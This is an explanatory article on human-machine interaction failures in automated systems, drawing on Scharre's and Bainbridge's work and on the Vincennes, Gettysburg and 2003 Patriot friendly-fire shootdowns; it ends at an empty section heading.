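# When automated systems work as designed but people cannot operate them

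## What it means for a system to work and still be inoperable

A human-machine interaction failure arises in the exchange between a machine and its operator, and can occur even when the machine meets its specification. For example, someone who wants to wake at seven in the morning might set an alarm clock to 7:00 without noticing that the setting is p.m. The alarm rings twelve hours late, although the clock is not faulty. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the mis-set clock as an everyday example of brittleness. An automated system does exactly what its instructions say, which makes it dependable but also maddening when the instructions don't suit the situation. Specialists in human factors, who draw on engineering and psychology to study how people use equipment, find the same pattern in warships, air defence batteries, airliners and cars, where it has killed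 people.

A system works as designed when it does what its specification required in the situation, whether or not the specification was wise. It is operable when trained, ordinary users can see its state, decide in time and act on it under real conditions. Engineers can establish that a system works as designed on a test bench with no operator present, but they need fairly typical operators to establish that it is operable, because a console that only its designers can run in a quiet laboratory is not. An inoperable system doesn't always cause an accident; sometimes its users just stop using it.

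### What the term leaves out

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical airport whose controllers have a new AI tool for scheduling the runway. When an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, the tool recommends where to fit it into the sequence, and the controller either accepts the recommendation or follows a different plan. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. Suppose the tool recommends a good sequence, but the controller needs too long to understand it. After a few such experiences, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, which the paper classes as disuse, or adopt them without understanding them, which it classes as misuse.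 In either case the tool's recommendations are sound, but the airport gains nothing from them or takes on a new risk.

If the same tool crashed, or issued a sequence that broke its own separation rules, it would be malfunctioning, and a repair would restore it to its specification. A wrong goal is a different problem. If the developers told the tool to minimise total delay but forgot about fuel, it might place an aircraft with nearly empty tanks at the back of the queue. The controller might see this at once, have ample time to respond and override the tool with one keystroke. The controller could still operate the tool, and the defect would be in its objective. Machine-learning researchers have their own literature on this problem. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament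 research institute, quotes a definition of machine-learning accidents that lists specifying "the wrong objective function" first among the causes.

Negligence is the hardest to distinguish from interaction failure, because nearly every interaction failure includes an action by the operator that looks foolish afterwards. A controller who was reading a newspaper despite having a clear recommendation, enough time and a working override was negligent. If other competent controllers, given the same screen and the same time to act, would probably have made the same mistake, it is an interaction failure, and replacing the controller would leave the next one facing the same problem.

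These boundaries are not always clear in practice, because a technical weakness may lie behind a failure of the exchange. Larwood and his co-authors suggest that the incomprehensible recommendation may come from input data at the edge of the range for which the developers built the machine, or from a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. Used loosely, the term could also cover almost any malfunction, since a sufficiently alert operator could have caught it. To avoid this, one can ask whether the exchange would have broken down even if the machine had met its specification, and classify each part of an accident separately when it has several causes.

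### The Defense Department's definition

The term has an official source in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 and amended it in May 2017, according to the cover of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quotes that version's list of causes of failure, which includes "human-machine interaction failures" as well as human error, malfunctions, communications degradation, software coding errors and several kinds of enemy action. UNIDIR used the definition word for word in its own study. The current publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It changes the phrase to "faulty human-machine interaction" but still lists it separately from human error and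 malfunctions.

The directive may soon be replaced, or may already have been. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue an updated directive. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September.

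The 2023 definition describes failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". A weapon can perform as designed but not as its commander intended, and on a plain reading of the "or" between "intended" and "designed", that counts as a failure. So does a loss of function that the crew only perceives. If they switch off a working system because they believe it has broken, they lose its protection. The directive is chiefly meant to prevent the "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

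Still, the document is a limited foundation. It applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed platforms, so it extends to airliners, cars or office software only by analogy. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but its glossary doesn't explain what makes an interaction faulty. To explain that, we need an account of what it means to control a machine.

### Control as prediction and correction

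Scharre, then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides effective control over an autonomous system into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave in its intended environment, including its limits and the conditions under which it will fail, so as to keep it out of situations it handles badly. The operator must also be able to correct the system when it departs from what the operator intended. Scharre calls the loss of effective control a failure whatever the cause, so his definition, like the directive's, includes machines that follow their programming exactly.

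How much harm a failure does depends on the hazard of the task and on the time that passes before someone can put things right. That time depends in turn on the type of control:

- In **semi-autonomous** operation (human in the loop) the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before it continues.
- In **supervised autonomous** operation (human on the loop) the machine carries on unless a person intervenes to halt it.
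- In **fully autonomous** operation (human out of the loop) the person cannot supervise the machine and intervene in time. Scharre's example is a household thermostat while the family is away: they learn how it behaved when they come home.

The directive uses similar terms but defines them slightly differently. It classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target, so a "fire and forget" missile can qualify even though it does not pause for approval after launch. It also counts operator-supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous ones. Scharre's scheme is more useful for studying operators because it classifies systems by what the person can still do while the machine is running.

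A semi-autonomous system waits when nobody responds, whereas a supervised one acts. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now envisions moving from the first kind to the second, from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

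Scharre regards the required approval as a natural fail-safe because a person who must authorise each engagement can stop after the first bad one. The argument is sound only if that person can tell a bad engagement from a good one in the time available. He concedes a similar limit for supervised systems, where communications may lag and the operator needs time to realise that something is wrong and decide what to do. UNIDIR is more doubtful. It argues in its paper that teams of humans and machines would not be enough, on their own, to prevent unintended harm, and it cites aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes substantially raised the operator's mental workload and left the operator struggling to follow what the system was doing.

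### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this should happen in "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. But they can automate only what they understand well enough to specify, which is mostly the routine part of the job. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not automate, and must also monitor the automatic equipment and take over when it is not working properly.

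Operators have to take over from the machine when something abnormal is happening, which calls for more than average skill. Yet they have had less practice than before because the machine has been doing the everyday work. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves, which people retain by using it and seeing the results. An operator called in by an alarm also has to work out the plant's present condition while the trouble develops, whereas someone who had been running it by hand would already know.

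Bainbridge cited older vigilance studies, which indicated that even a motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She also argued that if designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person can, then a person cannot check in real time that the computer has decided correctly. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training its operators.

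This argument is based on the structure of the job and supported by psychology. It gives reason to expect a certain kind of failure, but it includes no accident counts and does not estimate how often that failure will occur. It also does not show that automation makes an activity more dangerous overall; Scharre cites autopilots as having improved the safety of air travel. An activity can become safer on average while a growing share of the remaining accidents comes from the interaction between the machine and a person who is out of practice.

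### Three questions to ask of an accident

Put together, Scharre's two abilities and Bainbridge's account of the operator's job yield three questions that can be asked of any accident or abandoned system:

1. Could the operator see the relevant state?
2. Was there time to decide?
3. Did the controls do what the operator expected?

If the answer to any of the three questions is no for a trained, ordinary user, the system was not operable in that situation, however well its components ran. If all three answers are yes, the problem probably came from a malfunction, a wrong goal or a careless operator.

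An operator needs more than data on a screen to see the state of a system. An operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will follow is usually called situation awareness, and a person can know what is happening without knowing what it means or what will follow. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can also lead an operator to fail to use contradicting evidence that is in plain view, as when the imagined controller adopts a landing sequence without understanding it.

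When controls surprise their user, the cause is often a mode error, which is an action that would be right in one setting of the system but is wrong in its current setting. The alarm clock is again a clear example. Entering 7:00 would have been correct if the clock had been set to a.m. Its owner was not short of time, with the whole evening to notice the mistake. Some clocks make the setting easier to see than others, and a large "PM" beside the digits is better than a faint dot in the corner.

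The question about time is the one that yields to arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of an operator's available time that the incoming tasks require:

utilisation = arrival rate × time per task

Suppose a person must approve every item a machine puts forward, and a proper check takes 60 seconds. Forty items an hour take 2,400 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, or 67%. Ninety items would take 5,400 seconds, or 150%. The person can properly check only sixty of them, so the backlog grows by thirty every hour. To keep up, they must cut each check to 40 seconds or less, and at 40 seconds they have no time for a break or a second look at a doubtful item. Keeping a third of the hour free, as before, would mean checks of about 27 seconds.

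Waits can become long well before utilisation reaches 100%, because items do not arrive at even intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals are random and the length of a check varies randomly around its average, the mean wait before a check begins is the average checking time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the utilisation. With 60-second checks and a utilisation of 67%, the mean wait is two minutes. At 54 items an hour, a utilisation of 90%, it is nine minutes. If the item is an incoming missile or an aircraft short of fuel, nine minutes may be longer than the decision can wait, even though the operator is free for a tenth of the hour. The same calculation helps to determine how many vehicles one person can supervise. It also shows a limit to the protection that human approval offers. A machine that waits for consent remains semi-autonomous at any arrival rate, but at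 ninety items an hour its operator can give that consent on time only by checking less.

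## Aegis cruisers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 3 July 1988, while the American cruiser USS Vincennes fought a gun battle with Iranian boats, its captain had about three minutes and forty seconds to decide whether to fire on a single aircraft. He approved the engagement, and two missiles destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off, and its data showed the plane climbing steadily, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Some of the equipment that should have marked the jet as friendly was faulty that night, and the sailors on watch did not know it.

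### What Aegis does and who uses it

Aegis combines a long-range radar, the SPY-1, with computers that track many contacts at once, share data on them with other ships over a data link and control the ship's missiles. It gives each contact a track number, which the crew use to refer to it. It cannot identify the type of aircraft it is tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed this after the Vincennes shootdown and said identification still depended on human judgement.

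Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the shootdown, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew fought the ship from the combat information centre, a room full of consoles. Captain Will Rogers sat there with a tactical action officer, who was running the surface battle, and an air-warfare adviser on his left. At other consoles, an identification supervisor tried to establish what each aircraft was, a tactical information coordinator reported on the air picture, and an inexperienced officer coordinated the ship's own air defence. They talked over shared voice circuits.

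Four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed contacts as symbols with their course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. To find a contact's altitude, an operator had to select (or "hook") the contact and read the number from a text panel on the console, which also listed about ten other items, including range, bearing, speed and IFF codes. Rogers did not normally use his own panel and relied on what his operators told him, because they had more training in reading it.

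### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Flight 655 took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Vincennes had opened fire on the Iranian gunboats four minutes earlier. American intelligence had warned of an attack over the Independence Day weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The crew also knew about USS Stark, an American ship that Iraq had attacked by mistake the year before. Under standing instructions, they labelled the new contact "unknown, assumed enemy" only because it came from Iran.

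Aegis recorded its own data and most of the operators' button presses, so Fogarty could compare them with what the crew remembered.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Supervisor reads a military IFF code and announces a possible F-14 |
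| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Air-warfare adviser tells the task force that the ship will fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain decides to hold fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Captain turns the firing key |
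| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

The F-14 label came from a quirk of the IFF equipment. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, which is reserved for them, as well as in Mode III, which civilian aircraft also use. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, and Aegis recorded only Mode III replies from it. But the identification supervisor also had a separate indicator, which picked up replies from whatever patch of sky he had selected. He hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the patch stayed over the airfield. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s, and that the day's atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship. The supervisor attributed the code to the airliner. The indicator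 worked as designed, but an operator could easily assume that the patch followed the hooked contact, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy make it do so.

The missile controls also confused their users. The sailor supervising the missile system tried more than twenty times to assign a guidance radar to the contact. The computer rejected every attempt because the officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not completed the authorisation. When the system prompted that officer to select a weapon, he pressed "engage" four times instead. He found the correct button three seconds after the captain had turned the key. These errors cannot have caused the shootdown and may have delayed it slightly, but they suggest that the officer had little attention left for checking an altitude report.

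About 18 miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft with simpler equipment. Her captain saw that it was at 11,000 feet, would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no fighter radar signals, and he judged that it was no threat. Some of his crew recalled recognising it as a regular airline flight. The comparison is not entirely fair to Vincennes, because Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not heading towards her. Still, it shows that a crew could reach the right answer in the time available.

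### Why the crew reported a descent

The altitudes Rogers received were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the plane was descending. Three other members of the watch supported the coordinator, although Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

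One explanation is that the console displayed altitude but not its rate of change. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued fiercely with his boss for a rate-of-change indicator. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. Without the indicator, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, to learn whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's data show that the airliner was climbing at about 1,800 feet a minute in the last minute before the launch. At that rate, the number on the panel would have risen by only about 300 feet in ten seconds, for example from 12,000 to 12,300.

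Range appeared on the same panel, and it was falling quickly. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or have called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the coordinator had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who read miles of range as thousands of feet of altitude would see exactly that rate as the range fell from 11 miles to 10 and then 9. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but it was actually at almost 13,000 feet. A mix-up between range and altitude is the simplest explanation for these figures, though they don't prove that he made one.

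The other interface explanation concerns the track number. Vincennes first called the airliner 4474. A minute later Sides reported it over the data link as 4131, and the Aegis computer correctly matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 on the link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. According to Dotterway's thesis, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems* (1992), whose account Ding summarises, the crew of Vincennes may then have requested data on 4474, thinking it was still the airliner, and received data on a US Navy aircraft descending to land on a carrier. Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted its operators when it changed a number.

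Fogarty's timeline confirms the change of number and shows that at 06:52 someone aboard Vincennes hooked track 4474, then 110 miles away, for five seconds. Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had taken place, but he meant that two aircraft had not held the same number at the same time. An operator could still have used the old number by mistake. However, the tactical information coordinator, who made most of the reports of a descent, remembered noticing the change when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away, which is hard to reconcile with Dotterway's account. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his air-warfare adviser had called up on their displays. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the reassignment contributed to the false reports.

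### Scenario fulfilment or overload

The Navy's explanation was psychological. After the hearings, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. Based on their advice, he suggested that the tactical information coordinator had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. They called this "scenario fulfilment". The coordinator told investigators that he had used every gap on the voice circuit to remind his superiors of the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The air-warfare adviser passed the coordinator's reports to the captain without looking at his own panel. He said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and knew to be reliable.

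Later studies cited by Ding attribute the crew's mistakes to too much information combined with unwieldy displays, rather than to collective bias. Richard Pew, who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association, said that part of the problem arose when designers decided what to automate while they were still defining the system's basic architecture, without enough analysis of how people would perform with it.

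Scenario fulfilment explains why the error suggested an attack and why nobody corrected it, but it explains the timing less well. The coordinator had believed since 06:50 that the aircraft was an F-14, yet the captain kept receiving correct altitudes for more than three minutes afterwards. If the belief alone had distorted the data, the errors would probably have begun sooner.

Overload fits the timing somewhat better. One of the ship's two guns had jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. So many people were using the main voice circuit that its quality suffered and the crew had to switch to another. As the aircraft came within range, the coordinator was reading and reporting more often, from a panel that was easy to misread. But neither overload nor a poor panel explains why the adviser did not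 check. The crew's shared conviction that they were facing an F-14 probably did matter there, so the two explanations are compatible.

The way Rogers had organised his crew made them less likely to catch the error. For operations in the Gulf, he had moved the main responsibility for air defence from the ship's coordinator to the adviser beside him, who also had to speak for the ship on the task force's radio circuit. Crist thought the less experienced officer who took over the coordinator's console could not provide a proper double check. But he considered the reorganisation tactically sound and thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen its effect.

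A correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. In endorsing the report, Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship and this one had not answered any warnings. Fogarty found the warnings ambiguous, since they did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and he thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in the system. Still, the right altitude would have given the crew one strong reason to doubt the F-14 label. Fogarty listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

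The first official account repeated the false report of a descent. Crowe said that the aircraft was diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The aircraft was actually climbing inside the corridor. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one of these memories to a real reading from when the aircraft fell through that height, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

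### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

When the findings leaked in August 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators, not Aegis. The official recommendations also covered the displays. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens. Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the system, proposed that they also show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and he recommended more "human engineering" so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest. No one was disciplined. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

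Fogarty had also called for a study of stress in modern warships. The Navy set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), and built a six-workstation laboratory that imitated an Aegis combat information centre. In baseline tests there, officers worked through simulated peacekeeping encounters in busy coastal waters, where they could not assume that every contact was hostile. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reported that the systems then in use did not serve even experienced decision makers well.

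The researchers then built prototype displays to support two ways experienced people make decisions. In recognition-primed reasoning, a person recognizes a situation as similar to one they know and acts accordingly. In explanation-based reasoning, they construct a story to account for conflicting evidence, and scenario fulfilment can occur as they do so. The prototype brought together information that an officer would otherwise have to gather from several places. The researchers tested it mainly on pairs of officers acting as captain and tactical action officer, and tested new training on teams of three to five. They reported that both the displays and the training improved performance under stress.

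These simulator results cannot show whether the prototype would have helped the crew of Vincennes. The baseline finding matters more for judging that crew. If experienced officers also struggled with the existing displays in a laboratory, without being under fire, replacing the people on watch would not have removed the problem.

### USS Gettysburg: a fault that nobody on watch knew about

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, hours after the carrier had launched its first strikes, the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked the group with drones and anti-ship missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the cruiser's crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for one of those missiles and fired at it. The jet's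 two aviators saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18 that was approaching to land. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

The Navy's 152-page investigation, published in December 2025, lists many technical faults. The ship's IFF had intermittently displayed old information, failed to show replies in the secure military mode, and failed to match replies to the shared radar picture. Link 16, the data link through which friendly aircraft and ships share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The cruiser had also reduced her SPY-1 coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

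The IFF's failure to register friendly aircraft's replies was a malfunction, but it became an interaction failure because the people on watch did not know about it. Crew members had seen the problems earlier in the cruise, but nobody had reported them properly up the chain of command. The watch therefore had no good way to tell whether a contact without a friendly reply was an enemy or a friend whose reply the IFF had missed.

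As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half of the fast contacts approaching a ship are friendly aircraft and half are enemy missiles, which never give a friendly reply. If a working IFF set misses 2% of friendly replies, a contact that gives no reply is hostile with a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 98%. If the set is faulty and misses half of the friendly replies, the probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 67%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew who believe that the set is working will expect about one silent contact in fifty to be friendly, when the real figure is about one in three.

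The equipment faults were only part of the cause. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. The cruiser had rejoined the group three days before the shootdown and had not taken part in planning the strikes from which aircraft were returning. Its crew either did not hear calls to cease fire or ignored them. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that by the time commanders recognised the danger, it was too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. The Navy's public statement, as quoted by Janes, attributed the misidentification to a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. These are all failings of people and organisation, but the investigation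 also describes the faulty equipment at length.

Officers who briefed reporters on the findings added that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. They also announced 15 training initiatives. The $55 million went to Aegis deficiencies generally, so it does not show what repairing one ship's IFF cost. But the spending makes it hard to treat the shootdown as the failure of one crew, and the same fault could have misled other ships.

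The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. According to The War Zone, they found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. They called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", partly because he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew beforehand. The Navy replaced him a little over a month after the shootdown.

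In 1988 Fogarty had reached the opposite verdict on Rogers, finding that he acted prudently. Fogarty assessed Rogers on the information that was available to him and that he actually used, whereas the later investigators considered everything available to the captain of Gettysburg. Rogers would have been harder to defend by that stricter standard, because the correct altitude was on a panel in front of his adviser. Given this difference, either verdict may be a poor measure of how well the ship's systems served her captain.

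The remedies differ as well. Aboard Vincennes, a sailor who doubted colleagues' reports could have checked the console, which might have saved Flight 655, and a better display would have made the climb obvious. Aboard Gettysburg, checking the IFF would not have protected the two F/A-18s, because the operator would have found no friendly reply and felt more certain of the mistake. That operator needed to know the condition of the equipment and needed a source that did not depend on it, such as the carrier's knowledge of which jets were returning.

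## Patriot air defence: the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Early in the invasion of Iraq, 21 years before the Gettysburg shootdown, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait also mistook an aircraft that gave no IFF reply for an enemy missile. The crew shot down the aircraft, a British Tornado, killing both airmen. Ten days later, on 2 April 2003, Patriot crews in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied both incidents for the Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an officer had told the batteries to ready their launchers but had not intended them to fire.

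### How Patriot selects a target

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two soldiers conduct engagements, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The crews shot down both friendly aircraft under rules meant for missiles.

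When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks it and compares its characteristics, including its flight profile and whether it answers an IFF query, with stored criteria for each type of threat. If the track meets the criteria for a threat, the symbol for that threat appears on the operators' screen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot then waits for an operator to authorise the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

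Identification has its own manual and automatic settings, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Operators identifying tracks manually must weigh speed, location, IFF and electronic emissions. With automatic identification, the computer does this, so a crew in semi-automatic mode may be asked to approve an attack on something that only the computer has identified.

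### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, dates the loss to 23:48 GMT on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Some accounts wrongly give 24 March.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. Its flight path now matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and launched a missile.

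The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault and that the crew did not know. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the mission. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew had no reason to follow them because they thought their IFF was on.

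The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this had made the accident more likely. However, if a power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's identification equipment, the codes would not have helped.

The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

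Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The RAF inquiry says about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. Hawley may have been counting a shorter part of the sequence. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified, which is consistent with a one-minute decision. The RAF's investigators had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, so their figure is probably more accurate.

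The crew had a minute, which was long enough to launch. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, and the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. The inquiry called this crew "fully trained" but added that their training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

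US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that it attributed the accident to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, procedures, training or isolation. The British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because any aircraft's IFF transponder can fail, and that alone should not get it shot down.

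### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the engagement mode on automatic. Patriot could then track a target and prepare to engage it, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant as a safety measure, but it also made returning a launcher to ready the last step before a launch.

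In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). He was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, near Karbala in central Iraq, when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher would fire as soon as it became ready. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

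It was a mode error. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers and left the decision to fire for later.

There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley says investigators later attributed the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor, a PAC-3, turned on its own seeker as it approached the target's expected position and found White's jet instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

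Central Command's public summary gives a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the summary's finding that one battery had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that the headquarters had then designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The headquarters then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how an aircraft had been mistaken for a much faster missile.

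These accounts disagree about the track and the order. Hawley had read the reports of the Army's boards of inquiry, which remain classified. But he published his detailed version 14 years after the event, and his 2007 report describes the jet as misclassified and does not mention a false track. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The story of the ready order is credible, but it comes mainly from one well-placed source.

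Central Command's version points to a different problem for operators. According to its summary, the matching reports made the crews "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile. If two batteries were each wrong in one case out of 100, for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong in one case out of 10,000. But if the same interference or software misled both, they could both be wrong in nearly one case out of 100, and the second report would add almost no information. An operator who sees two matching reports can't tell from the screen which situation applies.

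The authorities also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News reported in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that the investigation had found violations of standard launch procedures.

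### Faulty equipment and misunderstood rules

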